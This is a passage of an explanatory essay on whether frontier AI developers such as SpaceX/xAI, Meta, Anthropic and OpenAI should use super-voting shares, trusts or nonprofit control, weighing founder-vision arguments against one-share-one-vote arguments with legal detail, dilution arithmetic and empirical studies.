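# Whether AI developers should seek super-voting control or other equity structures that concentrate decision rights over frontier AI

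## How shares, votes and board seats decide who controls an AI company

Super-voting control lets a person or group cast most of the votes in a company while owning much less than half of it. It usually comes from dual-class shares, which are two or more classes of stock with different numbers of votes per share, and the founders hold the class with more. Several developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, have adopted this arrangement or another that separates control from ownership. Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of them at Meta. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. A trust and the seven founders divide control of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

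Investors were arguing about such structures long before AI. According to Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026), supporters want to shield visionary founders from short-term market pressure, while critics warn that concentrating power among insiders weakens accountability. Both sides were thinking mainly of shareholders' money, but a frontier AI developer also decides whether to build and release systems that may harm people who own no shares in it.

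### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

In the traditional pattern described in the legal text *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, shareholders put up the money and choose the board of directors but do not run the business. The board appoints the chief executive and other officers, sets policy and oversees the officers' work. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* places management with the board unless the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, but according to Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials, every state has an equivalent of section 141.

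Shareholders vote on who sits on the board and on a few fundamental acts, such as mergers and changes to the charter. The chief executive makes day-to-day business decisions, including whether to start a training run, release a model or shut one down, though the board can take up these decisions if it chooses. So a person with most of the votes cannot, simply as a shareholder, order the company to withhold a model, but she can replace the directors, who can then appoint a chief executive willing to withhold it.

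A bare majority of votes normally wins every seat on the board. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, stockholders elect directors each year, each share carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes fill the seats. A holder with 51% of the votes can therefore outvote everyone else on each seat of a seven-member board and fill all seven. A charter can soften this with cumulative voting, which gives each holder as many votes per share as there are seats and lets them concentrate those votes on a few candidates. The other 49%, acting together, could then elect three of the seven directors. Where shareholders are scattered, a holder may need less than half of all votes, because the rule counts only the shares present at the meeting. If shares with a quarter of the votes are absent, anything above 37.5% of the total is enough.

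A majority can also remove directors between elections, with or without cause. If a charter gives some shares more than one vote, every reference in the statute to a majority of shares means a majority of votes. Super-voting shares therefore carry extra weight in votes to elect or remove directors, approve mergers, or amend the charter that created those shares.

Two arrangements can delay or prevent a majority holder from controlling the board. A company may stagger its board, so that only a third of the directors face election each year and, unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders can remove them only for cause. A new majority holder then needs two annual meetings to take over. A charter may also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, whom only that class can remove without cause. This can let a body that owns almost none of the company choose most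 of the board, even if someone else holds 50.1% of the general vote.

Shares, votes and board seats give their holders formal control, the legal right to decide, which can differ from real control, the ability to make a decision hold. OpenAI's directors used their formal right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but reversed the decision within days under pressure from investors and employees, as the blogger jeanne-s (2026) recounts. Employees who can leave, investors whose next payment the company needs and suppliers of computing power may all have real control that isn't written in any charter.

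### How founders lose votes and how share classes preserve them

An ordinary share combines a voting right with an economic right, which is a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. A founder who sells shares to raise money gives up some of both.

Frontier AI costs more than any group of founders can pay themselves. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). By then the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Selling new shares to raise money shrinks the fraction of the company that existing owners hold, which investors call dilution.

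If new investors receive a fraction *s* of the enlarged company in each of *n* funding rounds, a founder who starts with all the shares keeps (1 − *s*)ⁿ of the company. If each of ten rounds sells 20%, she ends with 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. She loses her majority in the fourth round, when her stake falls from 51.2% to 41.0%.

Anthropic's seven founders together held about 22% of the company's ordinary votes after its listing. Each had about 3.6% of the Class A stock (the ordinary voting shares) before the listing and 3.2% after it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their share of the company's value was smaller because some large investors own stock that carries no votes. At the offer price of $83, the seven holdings were worth about $139 billion, or an eighth of the $1.1 trillion at which the offering valued all outstanding shares.

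Super-voting shares slow the loss of votes without slowing the loss of ownership. Suppose such shares make up a fraction *e* of all shares and carry *k* votes each, while every other share carries one. Out of *N* shares, the super-voting class casts *keN* votes and everyone else casts (1 − *e*)*N*. The *N* cancels, and the class's share of the vote is

*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*).

This passes one half when *ke* is greater than 1 − *e*, or *e* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). A holder whose shares carry ten votes each therefore has a majority with more than 9.1% of the equity, and one whose shares carry twenty votes each has a majority with more than 4.8%. The table applies the formula to the founder who sells 20% in every round, assuming she keeps all the super-voting shares and investors get one vote a share.

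| Rounds completed | Founder's equity | Votes at 1 per share | Votes at 10 per share | Votes at 20 per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 41.0% | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| 11 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 48.4% | 65.3% |
| 13 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 36.8% | 53.8% |
| 14 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 31.5% | 47.9% |

With ten votes per share, the founder keeps control through the tenth funding round and loses it in the eleventh. Doubling that to twenty votes extends her control by only three rounds.

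The wedge is the gap between a controller's share of the votes and her share of the economic value. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each. Musk held 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, a wedge of 37 percentage points, according to a letter from investors reported by Fortune (2026). The formula would give him 88% of the votes for that equity, but it assumes that one person holds all the super-voting shares and no others. Musk owns both classes of stock, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that the company's first public filing listed him with 85.1% of the votes. Any of these voting percentages is enough for him to win every general shareholder vote.

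A share with a fixed percentage of the votes cannot be diluted. Anthropic's founders hold one through a company called Founder LLC, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Those votes do not depend on the founders' economic stake and will not shrink, according to the prospectus as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. All other shares split the remaining 49.9%, however many the company issues, so each founder's 3.2% of the Class A stock carries only 1.6% of all votes. In principle, the holder of such a share could own nothing else in the company and still pass every ordinary resolution, so the wedge between votes and ownership can be as large as the fixed percentage itself.

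### Public benefit corporations, controlled companies and sunsets

Votes determine who the directors are, but the law limits what they may do. Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual discretion because both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider outsiders' interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains in its account of a recent case.

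That case, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in July 2026, concerned MPower Financing, a student lender organised as a PBC. The company was running out of cash and accepted a rescue that would let two of its lenders raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, saying the directors had not searched hard enough for better terms. Directors of an ordinary company that is selling control must follow a process reasonably designed to get the best available price. The court held that this rule does not bind PBC directors and dismissed the suit. The statute protects a PBC director whose decision is informed, disinterested and not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

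The court was ruling on a financing and left open whether a milder form of special scrutiny might apply to the sale of a PBC. Still, the same protection would seem to cover both a board that delayed a profitable AI model out of caution and one that released a model of doubtful safety after weighing the matter. PBC status permits directors to put safety ahead of profit in a given case but does not require them to.

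Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, stock worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, which an investment fund could buy without much difficulty. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce the duty, and jeanne-s points out that the people who can sue have the strongest financial reasons not to. Because the duty is loose, the directors' own judgement decides how competing interests are balanced, which makes the choice of directors more important.

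Stock exchanges also require listed companies to give certain posts to independent directors. Nasdaq relaxes some of these requirements for a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. SpaceX qualifies because of Musk's votes. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies because its trust can elect a majority of the board, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and governance committee. The exemption therefore removes an outside check at the companies where shareholders already have the least power to provide one.

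A sunset provision ends special voting rights after a set time, on a particular event, or once the holder's ownership falls below a set level. Anthropic's depends on an event. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the 50.1% share without payment. A structure without a sunset can last as long as the controller keeps the shares.

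### The question in dispute

Frontier developers have combined these devices in three main ways. At SpaceX and Meta, founders control the company through super-voting shares. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls the for-profit company and can appoint and remove its directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects four of the seven directors, while the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, decide most other matters put to shareholders.

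The dispute is about who should have the final say over training, releasing or halting a frontier system, and whether developers should structure their shares to give that say to a chosen person or body. Whoever has the final say can make a decision stand when others inside the company object, including those whose money is at risk. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise comes from an interested party. Whether Anthropic would keep it through a year in which pacing costs tens of billions of dollars depends heavily on who can replace the directors and what those people want.

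Someone may think that investors should not decide when to release a dangerous system and still doubt that founders should. Someone else may trust a particular founder today but object to giving that founder control that could outlast the reasons for trusting them. Share structures only distribute power within a company, so people who want a regulator or court to have the final say may consider them all second best. For those who want to keep the decision inside the company, much depends on whether they expect a controller whom shareholders cannot remove to be more careful with frontier AI than one whom they can.

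## The case for founders holding the votes

Most defences of founder control are about making money rather than preventing harm. On this view, a founder may see value that she cannot prove to investors, and she needs secure control to pursue it. A newer argument, specific to AI, is that only someone investors cannot remove can hold back a system that is dangerous but would sell.

### A vision that investors cannot verify

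*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Goshen and Hamdani, argues that entrepreneurs insist on control, even though it ties up their wealth in a single company, because they want to pursue an "idiosyncratic vision". The usual explanation was that they want to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. An idiosyncratic vision is a business strategy that the founder believes will earn more than the market return, for reasons that outsiders cannot fully observe or verify. If she is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings. She wants control so that other shareholders can't stop her before she has had time to show that the strategy works.

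Suppose a founder's product is a year late. She may be incompetent, she may know that the business is doomed and be hiding it, or she may have hit an obstacle that she will soon clear. Investors can't tell which is true, and she can't prove it to them. Even if both sides know the same facts, they may disagree about the future. A contract can't settle the matter beforehand, because nobody can list every possible setback or describe each one in terms that a court could check. So whoever has control decides whether to carry on, change course or close down. Investors want control to limit agency costs, the losses they suffer when the person running a company shirks, blunders or diverts its money to herself, while the founder wants control so that she can finish the product.

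Investors controlled Henry Ford's first two firms. At the first, the Detroit Automobile Company, they wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they shut the firm down. At the second, after a similar quarrel, they replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed the firm Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on keeping control of his third, the Ford Motor Company. Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985 after losing a similar argument with its board over how to sell the company's office software.

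Goshen and Hamdani claim only that many founders have such visions, that some of them succeed, and that the law should leave room for them. They do not conclude that founders are always right, and they note that Cadillac prospered without Ford. Their argument makes sense for many ordinary businesses, because investors who back a mistaken founder lose only what they put in. It is less reassuring for frontier AI, where one founder's mistake could do people far more harm than the loss of an investment.

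Goshen and Hamdani's theory also gives only qualified support to super-voting shares. They rate a founder's freedom to pursue her vision as high whether she controls the company through super-voting shares or by owning most of the ordinary ones. But they rate agency costs as highest with super-voting shares, because a founder with a small stake loses less from her mistakes and has more of other people's money to divert. They prefer control backed by a large investment. They accept that when a company is too big for its founder to own most of it, she may refuse outside investment unless she keeps control through super-voting shares, and that she can get better terms when investors are competing to fund ideas. Both conditions have lately applied to AI founders.

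### Impatient markets and hostile bidders

Stock markets may make investors' doubts worse. In a 1989 model by the economist Jeremy Stein, which Goshen and Hamdani cite, investors judge a company partly by signals such as current earnings and cannot easily tell when managers have manipulated those signals. Managers therefore have a reason to raise current earnings at the expense of future earnings. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that economists dispute how common this is.

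Google's founders gave this problem as their reason for keeping super-voting shares. They told shareholders that the company had needed more than three years to ship its first Android phone and another three for the operating system to reach critical mass. The management scholars Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) also use Google as an example in their Fortune essay, *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*. They write that analysts pressed Google's parent, Alphabet, for years to cut spending on the AI laboratory DeepMind and the self-driving car company Waymo, and that the founders could ignore them. They add that AI suits founders protected by super-voting shares because computing capacity takes years and enormous sums to build.

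The argument that founders need voting control because investors are too impatient to fund AI was stronger when investors doubted AI. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier and more than its revenue of $14.58 billion, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Its shares rose after it announced the results. Investors who reward that much spending are not obviously too impatient to fund AI, though they might still be impatient with a company that paused to check whether its product was safe.

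Secure control also blocks hostile takeovers, in which a bidder buys a company against its managers' wishes. SpaceX argues in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its listing, that its takeover barriers discourage inadequate bids and push bidders to negotiate, which can improve the price. The company also concedes that the barriers could deter an offer that shareholders would have liked to accept.

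### Holding back a profitable system

The safety argument is that this protection also lets a developer hold back a model that may be dangerous. Suppose releasing a model would be very profitable, but the developer's researchers doubt that it is safe. Waiting costs shareholders money now, while much of the harm from release would fall on other people. If the company would be worth $1 trillion after releasing the model and is worth $800 billion while it waits, a bidder who intends to release it can offer $900 billion. The shareholders and the bidder would then each expect to gain $100 billion. Few bidders could raise that much, so the more likely threat is a dissatisfied shareholder who persuades the others to elect new directors. A founder with most of the votes can block both, and directors who know this can delay the release without fearing either.

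I think this is the best reason for a developer to seek such control, but idiosyncratic vision does not fully support it.

In Goshen and Hamdani's account, a founder and her investors both want the highest return and disagree only about how to get it. This describes a founder who delays a model because she expects an accident to ruin the company. It also describes Ford, who expected a better design to earn more and so held back cars that investors wanted to sell. The account does not cover a founder who would delay even at a permanent loss, because she is asking investors to pay for other people's safety.

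The argument also does not show that the protected person must be a founder. A nonprofit or a trust can shield directors from investors too, as OpenAI and Anthropic claim theirs do. And a founder can use the same votes to release a model that her directors want to delay.

### The terms at SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Thinking Machines

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. According to the prospectus, Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the listing. Higher figures, such as the 85.1% in the company's first public filing, also count shares he could acquire by exercising options. About 1.3 billion of his ten-vote Class B shares are restricted stock, which he keeps only if he meets performance and other conditions. He can vote these shares in the meantime, and they carry about a fifth of all the votes.

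Musk's share of the votes can grow without his buying any shares. When other holders sell Class B shares, those shares normally convert to Class A and go from ten votes each to one. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that the number of Class B shares fell from about 5.70 billion at the listing to 5.33 billion on 15 October. Musk had agreed not to sell for 366 days. If he still held all his shares in October, he had about 86% of the votes.

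Dilution cannot easily end Musk's control of SpaceX. As long as any Class B share exists, Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. Musk could therefore still choose most of the board even if new stock reduced his share of the general vote to less than half. SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to him, his family and certain permitted entities.

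The charter also protects Musk's job. Removing him as chief executive, chairman or director requires a majority of the Class B votes, so the board cannot dismiss him on its own. He held about 92% of the Class B shares at the listing, and a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle called his removal "effectively a self-vote". Ordinary super-voting shares give less protection, because a board can normally dismiss a chief executive who controls the votes. He must then replace the directors to get his job back, which at least forces the dispute into the open. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the SpaceX provision "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

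Zuckerberg's control of Meta is simpler. He is its chairman and chief executive, and his Class B shares also carry ten votes each. Meta's 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, put his share of the votes at about 61%, and he owned about 13% of the company.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin share control of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Together they have a little over half of the votes, again through ten-vote shares. They gave up their executive posts in 2019, and Sundar Pichai runs the company. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if the two disagreed about a model, each would need other shareholders' support to prevail, a modest check that SpaceX and Meta lack.

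Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. According to press reports that year, her vote as a director outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one director extra votes. Super-voting shares let a founder replace directors who disagree with her, while a weighted board vote lets her overrule them immediately, including on whether to release a model. She has that power only while she is a director, so she also needs enough shareholder votes to keep her seat.

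### Musk's demand at Tesla

Musk has argued on safety grounds that he should have more votes at Tesla, though not so many that other shareholders couldn't overrule him. Tesla has one class of voting shares, and he held about 13% of them in January 2024. That month he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, enough to be influential but still allow others to overturn him. Otherwise, he would prefer to build those products elsewhere. On an earnings call in October 2025, he said that he did not want to build a "robot army" without a strong influence over it, and that shareholders should still be able to fire him if he went insane.

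On 6 November 2025 Tesla shareholders approved a new pay award for Musk with more than 75% of the votes cast. It could give him about 424 million more shares and bring his stake to roughly 25%, which would give him the votes he had asked for. He would receive the shares only in stages, as Tesla meets targets that include a market value of $8.5 trillion.

Musk has too much control at SpaceX by the standard he set at Tesla, because nobody at SpaceX can overturn him. In October 2026 he said that special committees at both companies were considering a merger, which he called a good idea, according to Financial Express. He said that he would stay out of the committees' discussions and that shareholders would have to approve any deal. If SpaceX bought Tesla and kept its present charter, Musk would control Tesla's robots, and shareholders could not dismiss him.

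### Whether a founder's aims are better, and whether they last

The safety argument works only if the founder cares more than investors do about people outside the company, and her financial interests give little reason to expect that. Musk holds 42% of SpaceX's equity, according to the investors' letter that Fortune reported, so he would lose about $42 billion on paper if a delay cut the company's value by $100 billion. The large stake that Goshen and Hamdani recommend protects other investors, but it also increases what the founder could lose by being cautious. Many investors spread their money across the economy. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies could lose more from an AI disaster than it gained from one developer's early release, so it may have a stronger financial reason to be careful than the founder does.

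Defenders can answer that founders want more than money. Sonnenfeld and Tian argue that a controller's reputation and legacy depend on the company even after she has sold or given away much of her stake, often to charity. They say such people have "too much soul in the game, not just skin in the game". That may well make a founder work harder and think further ahead, but she could want to be remembered either for building the most powerful system first or for refusing to build it. Investors and the public have to judge which from her conduct, and she usually has the votes before a hard case arises.

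Aims can also change. Sonnenfeld and Tian, who favour super-voting shares for some companies but not most, say the structure fails when an ageing founder refuses to leave, a controller treats the company's money as his own, or unprepared heirs interfere. SpaceX's charter allows Musk to pass Class B shares to family members and certain trusts, and the shares keep their extra votes. Someone who trusts Musk's judgement about AI has no particular reason to trust the judgement of whoever receives the shares.

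The need for money puts pressure on even a sincere founder. Goshen and Hamdani point out that investors who pay in stages have real control over whether a business continues, whatever the founder's formal rights. A developer that needs another $50 billion for computing cannot use super-voting shares to make anyone provide it. If investors will pay only for a company that releases quickly, the founder may have to choose between being cautious and keeping her company going. Secure voting control is therefore most useful to a developer that can already fund itself.

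### Removing a founder who is wrong

Sonnenfeld and Tian reject sunsets that take effect after a fixed number of years. They write that more than half of the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades have controllers who stayed beyond 20 years, and that all of those controllers did better after their first ten years than during them. But they picked the companies for their success, so founders who declined after a decade had little chance of appearing in the sample. Studies that include the failures are better evidence, and their results are more mixed.

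Supporters of founder control also argue that a controlling shareholder can supervise a company's hired managers. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means warned that nobody has the power to do this when thousands of small shareholders own a large company. The argument fits Alphabet fairly well, since Page and Brin can dismiss Pichai. At SpaceX and Meta, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, which leaves open who supervises him.

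Companies without super-voting shares fail too. Almost all the failed companies that Sonnenfeld and Tian list, including Enron and Lehman Brothers, were single-class or private. Shareholders who can remove a founder may also remove the wrong one, as Ford's investors perhaps did. But the power to remove a founder lets shareholders correct a bad choice of leader, and defenders of founder control have no real substitute for it. They ask investors to judge each founder's character and record, which is good advice before buying. An investor who later changes her mind can sell, but the founder still controls the AI model.

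### What investors agree to, and who else is affected

Defenders also reply that investors know what they are buying. SpaceX stated on the cover of its preliminary prospectus that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes, so anyone who disliked this could refuse to buy or offer a lower price. One analyst told Reuters that some investors accept weak votes to get access to a rare company, and another said that most no longer value voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large funds, does value them and wrote to SpaceX before the listing to object (CII 2026), but investors still bought the shares.

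This reply is fairly strong for people who bought at the listing, but weaker for those who had backed SpaceX before February 2026. They had invested in a rocket and satellite company and became part-owners of an AI developer when Musk merged two companies he controlled. Investors can learn from disclosures who will control a company, but not everything that person will decide to do.

The reply that investors accepted Musk's control in return for a cheaper share does not cover people who never invested. Someone harmed by a model made no such bargain and cannot protect herself by selling. Defenders can fairly say that equal votes would not help her either, since only shareholders would get them. But investors' consent cannot justify a risk to her. Founder control is good for her only if the founder will take more care of her than shareholders would, or if someone outside the company can stop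 him when he does not.

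## The case for votes in proportion to ownership

The usual alternative to founder control is one share, one vote, under which each investor's votes are proportional to her stake. Its supporters believe that the people who bear a company's losses should be able to replace the managers who cause them. Shareholders may still choose badly, but they can remove a chief executive who keeps losing their money, even if she thinks she needs more time.

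Pension funds are the most persistent supporters of one share, one vote. Their main American association, the Council of Institutional Investors, adopted it as its first policy in 1985 and has members with about $5.2 trillion in assets. In *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to SpaceX before its listing, the Council accepted that founder-led companies can create great value but objected that Musk would not be accountable to the people supplying the capital. If SpaceX insisted on unequal votes, the Council wanted them to end within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. Thirteen state financial officers backed the letter, according to the Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026).

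Votes matter more when shareholders have few other remedies. Under the bylaws SpaceX proposed, shareholders would need 3% of the stock, about $53 billion at the listing's valuation of $1.77 trillion, to sue on the company's behalf. To put a proposal to a vote, they would need 3% of the voting shares and would have to solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk has about 82% of the votes, so nobody could meet that last condition without soliciting him.

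American stock exchanges once enforced something close to one share, one vote. By 1926 the New York Stock Exchange was refusing to list non-voting common stock, and it restricted dual-class companies until the 1980s. Exchanges now let companies list with unequal votes but don't let them later reduce existing shareholders' votes. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) examined 3,290 American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. The proportion listing with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Most technology companies that listed from 2020 onwards had unequal votes, including nearly all of the largest.

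Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (May 2026) extends the investors' argument to AI developers. Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, says that social media founders whom investors could not check did harm in the world and earned poor returns. It does not want a few "founder kings" to run AI in the same way. It published the brief while Anthropic was still private because investors have the most leverage before a company settles the terms of its listing.

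Equal votes per share would make founders answer to investors, but Open MIC also wants them to answer to the public. How well equal votes would protect the public depends on how much the public's interests overlap with investors' interests.

### How a small stake changes a controller's choices

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2018) explains that most companies have one of two safeguards against bad management. If ownership is widely spread, the managers have only a small stake, but shareholders or a takeover bidder can replace them. If one person owns most of the company, nobody can replace her, but she bears most of the losses from her own mistakes. A founder with most of the votes but little of the equity can't be replaced either, and bears only a small share of those losses.

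Suppose that a controller owns a fraction *e* of the company's economic value. She is considering an action that would give her a private benefit worth *B* and cost the company *L*. Her own shares lose *eL*, so she comes out ahead whenever

*B* > *eL*, or equivalently *L* < *B*/*e*.

If an action gives a controller a private benefit of $100 million and she owns 25% of the equity, she gains as long as the action costs the company less than $400 million. That limit rises to $2 billion if she owns 5%, and to $5 billion, or 50 times her private benefit, if she owns 2%.

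The danger grows faster as the controller's stake gets smaller. If a decision brings her a private benefit of $100 million, reducing her stake from 30% of the equity to 25% raises the largest company loss she would tolerate by about $67 million. Reducing it from 10% to 5% raises that limit by $1 billion.

A controller gets private benefits when she diverts the company's money to another business she owns, keeps a job that someone else would do better, or buys other companies to run a larger one. Bebchuk and Kastiel also count the satisfaction of building a legacy or moving the world in a direction she favours. At a frontier AI developer, that last benefit could be very large, since a founder may believe she is deciding how a powerful technology enters the world.

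The next table applies the formula to actual founders' stakes. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* puts Amodei's stake in Anthropic at about 2%, citing a press report from before the listing. The founders' holdings, valued at the offer price, imply a stake of about 1.8% each.

| Owner | Share of economic value | Company loss that $1 of private benefit can offset | Owner's part of a $100 billion loss |
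|---|---|---|---|
| Musk at SpaceX | 42% | $2.40 | $42 billion |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | 13% | $7.70 | $13 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders together | 12.6% | $7.90 | $12.6 billion |
| One Anthropic founder | 1.8% | $55 | $1.8 billion |

By this measure, Musk has the strongest financial reason of any of them to protect his shareholders, although he also has the most control over his company. A single Anthropic founder has the weakest financial reason but cannot act alone. If an action benefits one founder but costs the company money, the other six lose money and have reason to object.

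Controllers can also reduce these stakes without losing control. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined 122 controlled dual-class companies in 2017 and found that most controllers could cut their stakes below 10% and still keep a majority of the votes. Snap's two founders each owned about 18% when it listed and could have gone down to a minimum of 1.4% each and still kept control. A fixed share of the votes, like the one Anthropic's founders hold, has no such minimum.

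### What the same arithmetic means for a safety delay

A controller with a small stake also loses less money by being cautious. If moving the world in a favoured direction counts as a private benefit, so does preventing a disaster. Suppose holding back a model for a year would cost a company's shareholders $100 billion. A controller with 2% of the equity would lose $2 billion. If she cares enough about the possible victims to give that up, she will wait, even though the other shareholders lose $98 billion. An owner with Musk's stake would have to care far more to make the same choice.

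Suppose the controller who owns 2% of the company would pay $3 billion to be first with the most powerful system. She would release the model even if she expected an accident to cost shareholders $140 billion, because she would bear only $2.8 billion of that loss.

The gap between her votes and her ownership therefore lets her disregard shareholders' financial interests, but it doesn't determine what she does instead. People outside the company would welcome the first decision and fear the second, but Bebchuk and Kastiel would class both as governance failures because both sacrifice shareholders' money to the controller's own wishes.

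A founder with a small stake would probably take either decision more seriously than the dollar figures suggest. If nearly all her wealth is in the company, a fall of a tenth in its value costs her about a tenth of her fortune, whether she owns 2% of it or 42%. If she judges a loss by its share of her wealth, she might hesitate as much with the small stake as with the large one. But each of Anthropic's founders had about $20 billion of stock at the offer price, and someone that rich may care more about what happens with AI than about another billion dollars.

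If a founder owns 2% of a company, one share, one vote would let the owners of the other 98% overrule her, whether she is being reckless or being careful at their expense. It would not give her a larger stake in avoiding losses.

### What the wedge does to a company's value

If small stakes distort decisions, companies should be worth less when insiders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the equity. The best-known test, *Extreme Governance* (Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, 2010), assembled the first comprehensive data on American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. The paper measured company value by Tobin's *q*, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, and adjusted it for industry. Companies were worth more where insiders owned more of the equity and less where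 they held more of the votes. The evidence was clearest among companies whose insiders had a majority of the votes but a minority of the equity.

But this link doesn't show that the votes caused the low value. Gompers and his co-authors tried to isolate the cause by using features that companies had when they listed and that helped predict dual-class shares, such as being named after a person. This works only if the name affects value through the share structure alone. Adams and Ferreira doubt that it does, because a company with a founder's name often still has the founder or the family around, which can affect its value directly. In Gompers's estimates using these features, the harm from extra votes almost vanished, while the benefit of a large equity stake mostly survived. The study is therefore better evidence that founders should own a lot of their companies than that they should have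 fewer votes.

Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009) looked for decisions that might explain a lower value at dual-class companies. They followed 503 of these companies between 1995 and 2003 and measured the ratio of insiders' share of the votes to their share of the equity. Where the ratio was higher, chief executives earned more, and investors reacted worse to the companies' acquisitions. Investors also put a lower value on the companies' cash, and large capital projects added less to shareholders' wealth. The last result seems especially relevant to AI developers, which spend heavily on computing. But Masulis and his co-authors did not try to separate cause from correlation, and their ratio rises when insiders own less equity as well as when they hold more votes.

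Returns after a listing are a poor test of whether unequal votes do damage, because buyers who expect damage will pay less for the shares and may then earn normal returns. Scott Smart and colleagues (2008) found this pattern among 2,622 American companies that listed between 1990 and 1998, 253 of them dual-class. The dual-class companies sold for less relative to their earnings, but their shares did not do unusually badly afterwards. Insiders had in effect paid for their control by accepting a lower price at the listing. When 37 of the companies later gave every share equal votes, their shares rose by 5 to 6% more than expected, which suggests that investors thought the old structure had made the shares worth less.

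More recent returns look worse for companies with unequal votes. In *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, studied 63 American companies that each raised at least $1 billion when they listed between 2011 and 2021. It compared 30 companies whose controllers held a larger share of the votes than of the equity with 30 that had a single class of shares. By the end of 2025, the median company with unequal votes had trailed the market by 22.4 percentage points a year, compared with 16 points for the median single-class company. The gap was wider when MSCI compared each company with others in its sector. Among companies with full price data, the share prices of 19 of the 24 with unequal votes had at some point fallen more than 70% from their peak, compared with 11 of the 22 with equal votes.

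MSCI does not claim that unequal votes caused the losses. Its groups are small, and many of the controllers were corporate parents or private equity firms rather than founders. Meta was one of only four companies with unequal votes that beat the market, which counts against Open MIC's claim that shielding social media founders led to persistent underperformance.

By contrast, Ronald Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary shareholders in dual-class companies controlled by their founding families earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class companies without a family in control. The study covered large American companies from 2001 to 2017, when founding families held the super-voting shares at 89% of the dual-class companies. The higher returns may have compensated shareholders for the risk that the family would mistreat them, or the families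 may have been good at business.

### Young companies and old ones

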